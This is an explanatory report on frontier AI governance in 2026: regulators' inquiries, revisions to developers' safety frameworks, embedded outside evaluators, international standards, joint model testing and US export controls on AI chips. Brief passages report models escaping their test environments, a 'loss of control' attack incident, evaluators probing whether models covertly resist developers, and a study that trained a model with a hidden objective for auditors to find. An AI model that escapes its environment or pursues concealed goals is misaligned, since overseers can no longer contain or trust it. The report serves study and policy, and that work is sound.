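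The FTC later sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the agency wants marketing materials as well as documents on security incidents and safeguards. With both, its lawyers could compare what the companies told customers with what they knew. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also sits on the White House's AI task force, which Engadget considers more interested in helping the industry than in regulating it. A subpoena is only a demand for evidence, and the inquiry could end without a case.

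The states may act sooner. Engadget also reports that eight state attorneys general have sued OpenAI under consumer-protection law. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that California filed its own suit in November, in which Attorney General Rob Bonta called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

California also has a law written for this purpose, SB 53, which requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish and forbids materially false statements about whether they have done so. The penalty for a violation is up to $1 million, which is small for these companies, but the law makes following a voluntary framework a legal duty without prescribing the framework's conclusions.

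### Terms that their author can rewrite

A developer that finds its own framework too strict can change it. Anthropic's original policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pausing the training of more powerful models whenever it could not make them adequately safe, regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, removed that commitment. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

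Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while less careful ones carried on, the world could become less safe, because the others would set the pace and the careful developer would lose its influence and its ability to study the most advanced models. It also said that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, that a single company could not meet some of the security requirements without government help, and that governments had been slow to act. Anthropic replaced the pledge with published safety roadmaps and regular risk reports.

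The argument about competitors has some merit wherever safety depends on the least careful developer. But a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company, and it would hurt most when rivals are close behind. The new version therefore removes the commitment when it would have constrained the company most.

OpenAI had made a similar change in April 2025, when it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. If several developers adopt clauses like these, each can cite the others as a reason to continue. They could avoid this by agreeing to pause together, though antitrust law may limit such agreements.

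Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and its justification within 30 days. This requirement still allows a company to weaken its terms, as long as it does so publicly.

A company can also keep its wording and interpret it generously. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks of AI systems that speed up AI research. METR examined the reasoning with access to private data and, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models had been low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one METR researcher, Ajeya Cotra, went further and wrote that the threshold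 for "dramatic acceleration" appeared to have been crossed. Reasonable people can disagree about a threshold this vague, and when they do, the company's own interpretation determines what happens next unless a regulator intervenes.

### What became of the outside evaluators

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same and give them "employee-like access". By watching a model's development and talking to the people building it, the evaluators were meant to notice problems that a test of the finished product would miss.

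Negotiations over publication were difficult. Reuters reported in October that both companies wanted significant control over what evaluators could say because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A later Reuters story, carried by NDTV as *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, describes the terms Anthropic eventually gave METR. Six METR employees received office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, but customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remained off limits. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

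OpenAI announced its evaluators on 16 November. The two companies' arrangements differ a good deal:

| Evaluator and developer | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assess risks across the company | Employee-like access; may publish, subject to redactions |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | Review the company's account of chemical and biological risks | Narrow access; needs approval to publish |
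| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Find out whether models covertly resist their developers' intentions | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR at OpenAI | Look for misbehaviour in the company's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | Sets its own priorities within that run |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Judge the quality of the company's alignment tests | Six weeks on site |
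| Goodfire at OpenAI | Study the inner workings of models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers; will publish some findings |

Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluators cannot read the company's internal messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo Research, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, said only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

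Apollo's agreement also limits what it can publish from its conversations with OpenAI employees. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

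Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and considers all four organisations good choices, but concludes that it falls short of what Altman promised. OpenAI presented the assessments as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, which requires much less, so it can plausibly claim to have kept those commitments while breaking Altman's promise. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had fired, accused the company of quietly abandoning Altman's pledge. He knew how such work operated because he had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but he is not a neutral witness, since he is a former employee in a dispute with the company.

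Better access does not guarantee that the public learns more. On 5 November METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from a project that began before the September pledge. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might show other developers how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

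His concern about helping competitors is reasonable, but it leaves outsiders relying on METR's word and independence. Money is the obvious threat to that independence. Anthropic's first choice as an embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already ran a joint business group. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for the work. It also cites an open letter in which a group of evaluators argued that nobody should assess a company if they have other significant business with it.

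In finance, regulators can inspect auditors' work and punish them for negligence. No regulator in the United States has similar oversight of the outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the developers choose which evaluators to admit. The European AI Office could partly provide that oversight for models sold in the EU. It receives providers' reports unredacted, so it could check whether redactions in the public versions protect trade secrets or hide weaknesses, without showing the details to competitors.

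## Writing technical standards and shared tests

Under the White House Accord, each developer's auditor can choose its own tests, so two companies could both pass without anyone learning which has the safer models. A technical standard would give auditors in every country the same method. Standards bodies know how to write one, but writing it takes them years, and their best-known AI standards cover how companies organise themselves rather than what their models can do.

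### From proposal to published standard

The main international committee for AI standards is ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, which ISO and the IEC, its counterpart for electrical technology, set up in 2017. The committee's members are national standards bodies, such as BSI for the United Kingdom, and those that commit to working on the texts are called participating members. The stages below follow ISO's guide to voting and *Opplæringstrinn II*, a training course from the Norwegian standards body, Standard Norge.

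| Stage | What happens | What it takes to move on |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Members decide whether the world needs the standard | A majority of participating members in a vote of about three months, with at least five nominating experts |
| Preparation | A working group writes drafts | Consensus among the experts |
| Committee | Participating members comment, usually for eight weeks | Consensus among members; the committee can skip this stage |
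| Enquiry | All of ISO's national members comment and vote for three months | Two-thirds of participating members in favour, and no more than a quarter of all votes against |
| Approval | Members vote yes or no on a final draft for two months | The same thresholds; committees skip this stage by default |
| Publication | ISO's secretariat issues the text | |

If 30 participating members and 10 other countries vote at the enquiry stage, the draft needs at least 20 votes in favor from the participating members and no more than 10 votes against from all 40 countries. Eleven national bodies can therefore send it back. Experts in the working group formally speak for themselves. If the Irish body nominates a Google engineer, she doesn't represent Ireland, but the rule doesn't prevent her from considering Google's interests.

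ISO's default path to a standard takes up to 36 months, and its shortest takes about nine. The full process takes slightly longer, because ISO starts counting only when members have approved the proposal. A developer that releases a major model every six months, as Moonshot has, would release six in 36 months. Rules for recording a test or reporting its margin of error could last a decade, but a list of hacking tasks might be too easy for new models before the committee had finished voting on it.

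### How a voluntary standard gains force abroad

A legislature can write a standard into law. California's SB 53 makes large developers explain in their safety frameworks how they incorporate national and international standards. Colorado's AI law, as enacted in 2024, offered a defence to companies that found and fixed a violation and followed either an American risk framework or the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. When several countries refer to the same standard, a company can prepare one set of documents for all of them, which Faveri and colleagues call regulatory interoperability. A law that refers to a specific edition of a standard goes out of date when that edition does, but if the law refers to the latest edition, a committee in Geneva can change what it requires without a vote in the legislature.

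In the European Union, the Commission asks the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write a standard that matches particular articles of a law. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, officials then check whether the text reflects those articles and, if it does, publish a reference to it in the Official Journal. After that, authorities presume that a company following the standard complies with the articles it covers, which is called a "presumption of conformity". The standard remains voluntary, but a Korean firm that sold recruitment software in Germany without following it would have to prove compliance another way, which would usually cost more and carry more risk.

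The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade obliges members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those standards would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim such as safety or national security. Peru used this rule to challenge an EU regulation that allowed only one species of fish to be sold as sardines. An international food standard allowed other species with suitable labels, and the WTO's appeals body ruled for Peru in 2002.

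This rule would have less effect on frontier models than on products such as fish, because the agreement covers only goods. It applies to a medical scanner containing AI, but access to a model on a foreign server is probably a service, and the WTO's rules on services give international standards a much weaker role. Enforcement has also been weaker since December 2019, when the WTO's appeals body no longer had enough judges to hear cases. A government that loses a case can now block the ruling by appealing.

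Contracts can bind companies that foreign laws don't reach. If a hospital in Chile requires its software supplier to hold a certificate, a supplier that lets the certificate lapse breaks the contract and may owe damages. Governments can set the same condition on a much larger scale when they buy software. But a developer with few rivals can refuse such a clause, and a buyer that needs its model may have to buy it without one.

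### What the finished standards cover

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system. To be certified, an organisation must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess risks and effects on people, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside certifier checks that it does this. The organisation decides which of its activities the certificate covers and how much risk it will accept, and no model has to pass a test. A developer could therefore follow its procedures perfectly and still release a model that helps criminals break into banks.

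The European work has gone slowly. In May 2023, the Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards to support the AI Act by April 2025. A Council of the EU timeline shows that a second request moved the deadline to August 2026, when the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software used in hiring or policing, were due to begin. In a newsletter, Adam Leon Smith blames the delay on the complexity of the work, the standards bodies' limited resources and the difficulty of reaching consensus in an unusually large and diverse committee. The Act also contained requirements that no international project had addressed.

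In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on delayed drafts that did well at the enquiry stage. Their *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this an exceptional and temporary measure, and leaves comments from the enquiry for the next edition. According to the law firm CMS, some of the drafters objected that the streamlined process was likely to seriously harm standardisation, and other critics said that a smaller drafting group weakened the principle of consensus.

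The first of these standards, EN 18286, is another management standard, for providers of high-risk systems. The two bodies adopted it on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026), a law firm's bulletin, confirms that it was the first AI standard to give a presumption of conformity, which covers the Act's article on quality management.

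By then the EU had postponed the duties themselves. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lists the late standards among the reasons complying had proved more burdensome than expected. The standards committees, which have no power to amend the Act, had in effect helped to change its timetable. The duties for most high-risk uses now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI safety components in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

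EN 18286 took about 38 months from the Commission's first request to adoption, nearly as long as the AI Act itself, which took about 39 from proposal to publication. This is some evidence against one of the main arguments for standards, that they adapt faster than regulation. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) relies partly on that argument when it calls private standards the best governance realistically available for AI. It also warns against rejecting standards for falling short of an ideal that no institution could meet. Comparing the two timelines is a little unfair, since legislators were still changing the Act during the first year, and revising a standard should be quicker than amending a law. The comparison still suggests that a standard loses much of its speed once it has to satisfy a statute.

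On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed reducing the average time for a European standard from around six years to four, according to Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026). Prompt Media's *Comisia Europeană propune reducerea de la șase la patru ani a timpului* (2026) reports that companies could also use some interim results to show compliance before a standard was finished. The second change may matter more for AI, because even in four years Moonshot would make eight releases.

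### Dangerous capabilities and model weights

Neither ISO/IEC 42001 nor EN 18286 contains a test for dangerous capabilities or specifies how well a developer must protect its model weights. ETSI, the European telecommunications standards institute, published baseline security requirements for AI models and systems in 2025, but these are written for the whole industry and fall far short of what a frontier developer would need against a foreign intelligence service. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report from the research organisation RAND, is the best-known attempt to describe that kind of defence. It sets out five levels of security, from stopping amateurs to stopping the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A developer can adopt a level voluntarily, but RAND is not a standards body and nobody certifies that the developer has met it.

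Testing for dangerous capabilities is harder to standardise because the methods are still changing. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* describes the science as "nascent and evolving", and covers human uplift studies as well as benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks). In an uplift study, some participants attempt a task with the model's help and a comparison group attempts it without. The difference in their results shows how much the model helps, which matters more than whether it can answer an exam question about viruses. But recruiting and training participants takes months, so a stronger model may be on sale before the study ends.

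The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, wants testing practice to advance alongside longer-term standards. This position has merit, even though developers have an obvious interest in avoiding a fixed test they might fail. If a committee standardised a bad test today, every developer would have a reason to optimise for it.

In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, does most of the standards work on frontier AI. It is part of NIST, the federal measurement agency, and it tests models and writes voluntary guidance. NIST has also tried to shorten the early stages of standard-setting by writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts that anyone can comment on before a standards body takes them over. NIST AI 800-2, its guide to automated tests of language models, has already had influence abroad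 through a network of government institutes.

### Shared tests before shared standards

Ten governments and public bodies formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. By February 2026 it had changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and UK AISI, the British institute, wrote in a post that the network had refocused on the science behind evaluation. The American and British institutes had already dropped "safety" from their own names. The network's more technical name may have made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in it.

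The members learn by running the same tests and comparing the results. In their first joint exercise, in November 2024, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 for its general knowledge, its tendency to invent answers and its performance in several languages. Small differences in method changed the scores.

*Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, describes the second exercise, which tested whether models follow safety rules in different languages. The institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Telugu, Farsi and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied by language and type of harm. The automated judges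 that scored the answers disagreed with human reviewers in some cases, so the scoring could account for part of an apparent difference between languages.

The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested agents, which are AI systems that plan and use tools to carry out tasks. It covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*, 2025). The institutes were more interested in the problems of running such tests than in how the models scored. The EU's AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests (European Commission, *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise*, 2025). The published lists of participants for the second and third exercises don't include the United States, home to most of the leading developers.

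These comparisons have to come before a standard. If laboratories in Nairobi and Tokyo test the same model and get different scores, a developer could choose whichever laboratory passes it. In July 2026 the network finished its first best-practice guidance, which UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises. The guidance recommends that evaluators define what they want to learn before choosing a test, match the settings and scoring rules that affect comparisons, and keep refining how they get a model to perform at its best. It appeared about 20 months after the network's founding, which is faster than ISO's default path, but it covers only automated tests of language models. The members intend to turn to agents next.

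Countries can share a test method while keeping the questions secret. According to UK AISI, Canada's institute argues for being open about an evaluation's purpose and methods but withholding sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical or biological weapons. Publishing those questions could help an attacker and make the test easier to game. ISO could standardise how to build and run such a test, but an institution would still have to hold the questions, and other countries would have to trust it.

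The network works quickly partly because it is small and its guidance is not binding, but this also limits the guidance's legal effect. Under the WTO agreement, an international standards body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members, so the ten-member network does not qualify. A government outside the network could ignore the guidance without risking a trade complaint, unless ISO or a similar body adopted it.

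### Who gets to write them

Influence over international standards depends on more than economic size. In *The New Global Rulers* (2011), the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli studied ISO, the IEC and the board that writes international accounting rules, using surveys of companies in several countries and industries. The most influential companies were those whose national bodies passed on information early and presented a single position. Europe's coordinated national bodies suited this system better than America's many competing ones. Companies that lost had to pay to switch to someone else's design.

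On this theory, European firms should do well in writing management standards for AI. They also have an advantage in the voting, since each European country has a vote at ISO and the United States has only one. Frontier tests could turn out differently because few people know how to design them, and many of those people work for the developers or for a few institutes and nonprofits. The network's guidance builds on NIST AI 800-2, so an American agency supplied much of its starting point even though the United States had skipped two of the joint exercises.

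The shortage creates a conflict of interest that is hard to remove. An engineer who can write a good test of a model's hacking ability may work for a company whose models will have to pass it. She might write a test that those models already pass, but without her help the test might be easy for developers to beat.

The same problem has led to a dispute over JTC 21, the joint committee writing the European standards. In a January 2025 letter to the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, the European Commission (2025) acknowledged that industry supplied most of the participants, but called this "a functional feature of standards which are highly technical". It said there were more than 200 experts. A complaint to the European Ombudsman, who investigates the EU's institutions, alleged that big technology companies prevailed in the committee. The complainant also objected that the public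 could not see the minutes or find out whose interests the members represented.

Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho opened an inquiry and, on 27 November 2026, called on the Commission to address the openness of the standards bodies (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Commission already pays for some experts from universities, small firms and civil society to take part. Its October proposal would strengthen the standards bodies' duties to include these groups and would make certain standards free to read.

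Publishing committee members' interests takes little effort and would help outsiders judge a draft. Funding more participants is also worthwhile, but it won't give a consumer advocate the expertise to design a biological uplift study. It might work better to separate two decisions that committees tend to combine. Specialists would decide how to measure a capability, and a much broader group, including governments of countries without frontier developers, would decide how much of it is acceptable.

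### When a certificate means little

A poor standard may go unnoticed until a product certified under it fails. The French company PIP sold breast implants across Europe with certification from the German firm TÜV Rheinland, which had audited PIP's quality system. In 2010 French authorities discovered that PIP had been filling implants with industrial silicone. TÜV Rheinland made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance, and never had the implants inspected. The rules were partly to blame because they made it much easier for PIP to deceive its auditors. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that the certifier had no general duty to inspect the devices or make surprise visits.

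An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate similarly covers the organisation rather than its products. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had obtained one, and it has since disclosed incidents in which its models went beyond their test environments. These incidents do not necessarily mean that the certifier made a mistake, because the standard does not assess whether a model will stay within its limits. A customer or government would be wrong to treat the certificate as evidence that it will.

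Standards for testing models could fail in a less visible way. If 10 of 100 models are dangerous, and a test passes all 90 safe models and 6 of the dangerous ones, the share of dangerous models falls from 10% before certification to 6.25% among certified models. That improvement is probably smaller than a buyer would expect from an international standard. With only a few frontier models each year, accidents could also take a long time to reveal how weak the test was.

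Evaluators can test an audit method by planting a fault in a model and seeing whether auditors find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model requests, failed. A standard that let developers limit auditors to sending requests could certify a model with the same fault.

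## Controlling compute through export licences

American export licences have more force abroad than any declaration, code or standard on AI, and other governments have less say in them. A developer that ignores a technical standard may lose a certificate, but a company that ships advanced AI chips without the licence it needs may lose access to American technology altogether, even if the company is Taiwanese, the buyer is Malaysian and the chips never pass through the United States.

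### How American law reaches a factory in Taiwan

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply only to items that are "subject to the EAR". These include American items, anything located in the United States, and foreign products in which controlled American parts make up more than a set share of the value, usually 25%.

Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that the foreign direct product rule can cover even a product made entirely abroad with no American parts, because the maker used American software or equipment designed in the United States. Nvidia's AI chips come from the Taiwanese factories of TSMC, the largest contract chipmaker, which depends on American machines. The chips are therefore subject to the EAR when they leave the factory and remain so after another Taiwanese company builds them into a server.

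A sale of such an item does not always need a licence. BIS requires one for some items because of the destination, as with advanced chips for China, and for others because of what the buyer will do with them. The end-use controls in BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) cover nuclear work, missiles, and chemical and biological weapons, among other uses. They usually depend on what the seller knows. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) points out that "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller who suspects a controlled use cannot avoid the control by not asking.

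BIS also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that need a licence for some or all American items. It added the Chinese technology company Huawei in 2019 and extended the foreign direct product rule to it in 2020. TSMC then stopped making Huawei's chips, and Huawei's phone sales collapsed. A company on the list can still buy through a subsidiary that is not on it. In September 2025 BIS tried to close this gap by covering any company at least half owned by firms on the list. It then suspended the change until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) as part of a trade truce with China. PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges* (2026), a digest of official notices, lists a further extension.

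Foreign firms obey US export rules partly because no country can make an advanced AI chip alone. Nvidia and AMD design most of these chips in the United States, largely with American software, and TSMC makes them. To print the finest circuit patterns, TSMC needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML produces. ASML makes the light sources for those machines in San Diego. If TSMC defied BIS, it could lose spare parts and servicing for the factories that supply all its other customers, which would cost it much more than giving up a few Chinese orders.

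### From the first chip controls to the AI Diffusion Rule

The controls on China that BIS introduced in October 2022 covered chip-making tools as well as chips. A year later, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) extended the licence requirement for chips to more than 40 countries and to companies anywhere with a Chinese parent. Controls on advanced memory chips followed in December 2024. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence for chips sent to any country and sorted countries into three tiers. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists 18 allies and partners that could have received chips under an exception. BIS would have presumed denial for countries under an American arms embargo. Other countries, including Poland and India, would have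 had a presumption of approval up to a national cap. Each customer could also have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. In May 2025, days before companies were due to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

That announcement left exporters unsure whether BIS had also stopped enforcing the older licence requirement for Chinese-owned companies abroad, which the Diffusion Rule had moved into a different part of the regulations (Holland & Knight, 2026). BIS answered only about a year later, in guidance issued over a weekend. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that the older requirement had applied all along. Nobody outside the companies seems to know how many chips were shipped in the meantime. NTD's *US Takes Step to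 Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that data centres could keep using the chips they already had.

### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the Diffusion Rule and replaced its worldwide licensing with narrower controls. As an interim final rule, it took effect immediately, while BIS collects comments until 19 January 2027. Unusually, BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes this as a sign that the agencies disagreed about whether to issue it.

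The main control requires a licence to supply data centres abroad that give companies from China or the other listed countries more than 12 million TPP of computing. BIS decides applications case by case. Unlike most earlier chip controls, this one can apply long after delivery. If a data centre later takes on enough Chinese customers to pass the limit, whoever holds the chips must get permission, even if somebody else imported them.

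BIS cannot inspect every data centre, so before shipping, suppliers must obtain records of each site's customer checks and resolve any refusal to answer. The supplier must also tell the buyer that restricted uses will need permission. The data centre must then ask its customers whom they are working for, since work for a Chinese company counts even when it comes through an intermediary.

A data centre that already supplied a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese companies has a 90-day grace period, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face "future export restrictions". The rule does not define "significant" here, although A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) says it is reasonable to expect the 12 million figure to apply. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) notes that BIS has not explained what happens to a data centre that applies in time but gets no licence.

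A separate requirement covers advanced chips going to or moving within Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, regardless of the customer. BIS considers the risk of diversion to China unusually high in these countries. According to National Law Review, officials will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well its government cooperates with American enforcement. A legitimate buyer, such as a Thai university, could therefore wait longer for chips because of failings in its country's customs service.

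Recipients with an American parent company are exempt from the licence requirement for the five countries if the supplier files monthly reports on the products, quantities and parties. Computing used only for commercial recommender systems, which rank or suggest products and content, is exempt from the 12 million limit if the supplier reports the arrangement. Systems that generate text, images or software do not qualify. Chips already on their way had 30 days to arrive under the old terms.

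Chip designers also face new limits. Manufacturers must presume that certain advanced chips are restricted data-centre chips, and BIS removed some of the ways to rebut that presumption when the designer or its parent company is in the five countries or various others. Holland & Knight warn that Israeli designers cannot qualify for automatic authorisation, so those without individual approval face immediate disruption.

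### Why law firms disagree about the UAE

Holland & Knight list the United Arab Emirates among the destinations with a new licence requirement, while Legal 500 describes the rule as preserving the country's favourable treatment. Both descriptions fit the rule's text, and they differ because of an amendment BIS made in July 2026.

Exports of advanced chips to the UAE had required a licence since 2023. In July BIS moved the country into a group of close partners (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status*, 2026). Membership would normally have ended the licence requirement, but BIS kept it for advanced chips and exempted a list of approved organisations (see also Covington, *US Department of Commerce Grants the UAE Additional License Exception Eligibility*, 2026). When BIS returned to licensing by country group in November, it had to name the UAE separately to preserve this arrangement.

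Most shipments of advanced chips to the UAE therefore still need a licence, and BIS presumes it will grant one. No licence is needed if the recipient and all end users are on the approved list. But even an approved organisation needs permission if its data centre will give Chinese companies more than 12 million TPP.

### A data centre in Johor

Selat Compute, an invented company with Malaysian owners, runs 4,000 H100s in the Malaysian state of Johor. It rents 1,500 of them to the Singapore subsidiary of an AI developer in Shenzhen. It now wants to buy servers containing 2,000 newer Nvidia chips from a manufacturer in Taiwan.

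The manufacturer's lawyers first establish that the chips inside the servers make them subject to the EAR. Shipping the servers to Malaysia requires a licence, and Selat has no American parent that would exempt them. The lawyers then ask Selat who its customers are. Its records show that the Shenzhen developer has access to about 23.7 million TPP, nearly twice the limit, so the manufacturer needs a licence for that reason too.

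Selat must also get its own licence by 17 February to continue the current rental of chips it already owns. It could instead cut the developer back to 750 H100s, or 11.9 million TPP, which should put the rental outside the rule if "significant" does mean 12 million. The new servers would still need a licence because of where they are going.

Suppose BIS approves the purchase on those terms. A year later, an Indonesian customer that rents 1,000 of Selat's H100s starts training a model for a company in Beijing. Once Selat knows about the work, it needs permission to continue, even though no chip has moved and the customer is neither Chinese nor Chinese-owned. Selat may never find out unless the customer tells it, so its contracts will probably require customers to disclose such work.

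The result would be different for another owner or another type of customer:

| Owner and customers of the Johor site | New chips need a licence because of Malaysia? | New chips need a licence because of the customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysian owner, no customers linked to China | Yes | No |
| Malaysian owner, Shenzhen developer with 1,500 H100s | Yes | Yes |
| Malaysian owner, Chinese shop's recommender system only | Yes | No, if the supplier reports it |
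| American owner, no customers linked to China | No, with monthly reports | No |
| American owner, Shenzhen developer with 1,500 H100s | No, with monthly reports | Yes |

An American competitor next door can expand without waiting for BIS, as long as it avoids large Chinese customers. Whatever its purpose, the exemption gives Malaysian companies reason to suspect that the rule is partly commercial.

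### Whether renting out computing is an export

BIS had long advised cloud companies that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR because the provider is "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user", as quoted by WilmerHale. BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to give it power over remote access. The bill had not become law when BIS issued the rule, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027. BIS's support for the bill suggests that its officials doubted whether existing law was enough, though agencies sometimes ask Congress to confirm powers they believe they have.

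BIS can reply that it is regulating hardware. It has always been able to forbid the sale of a pump to someone who will use it in a weapons programme, and by the same reasoning it can forbid the sale of chips to someone who will rent them to Chinese companies. The EAR also define a transfer within a country to include a change in an item's use. This argument seems fairly strong for new shipments, but it is weaker for chips that a data centre lawfully bought and installed years ago and still uses as before, because nothing has been shipped or transferred.

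In its explanation of the rule, BIS maintains that the 50% limit on a Chinese customer's share of a data centre has applied since 2023, and it advises anyone who exceeded the limit without a licence to report themselves. Morrison Foerster call such claims about earlier deployments "contestable". An operator that relied on BIS's advice about computing capacity must now either report something it believed was legal or stay silent and risk an inquiry from BIS.

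The choice of penalty may reflect some of this doubt. WilmerHale notes that BIS has not identified which prohibition a licence for existing services would lift. BIS threatens to make it harder for those data centres to get future chips, whose export it clearly can restrict. That could be enough in practice, since an operator that cannot buy the next generation of chips will soon lose its customers.

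A court may not settle the question for years, because Congress has exempted most export decisions from ordinary review. The most likely test is a case where BIS tries to fine a company and the company argues that the agency exceeded its powers. BIS could lose, because American courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute since 2024.

### How other governments come to have similar controls

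The United States has the most control over chips, but it needs other countries' help to control the machines that make them. If ASML or the Japanese firm Tokyo Electron could sell freely to China, Chinese factories could replace many of the American tools they had lost.

The obvious forum for a common policy is the Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 states have coordinated export controls since 1996. It is not a treaty. Members agree on lists of weapons and dual-use goods (civilian goods with military uses), and each government applies the lists through its own laws and makes its own licensing decisions. Changes to the lists need consensus, and Russia, which is a member, has blocked many proposed controls since it invaded Ukraine in 2022. China is not a member.

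Governments have got around the deadlock by adopting matching controls separately. In September 2024 BIS restricted exports of quantum computers, some chip-making tools and other technologies that Wassenaar had not agreed to control. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *New Export Controls on Advanced Technologies* describes the accompanying exception for "implemented export controls", which lets countries that adopt equivalent controls receive the items without an American licence. No Wassenaar member can veto this arrangement, but the United States decides which countries' controls are equivalent.

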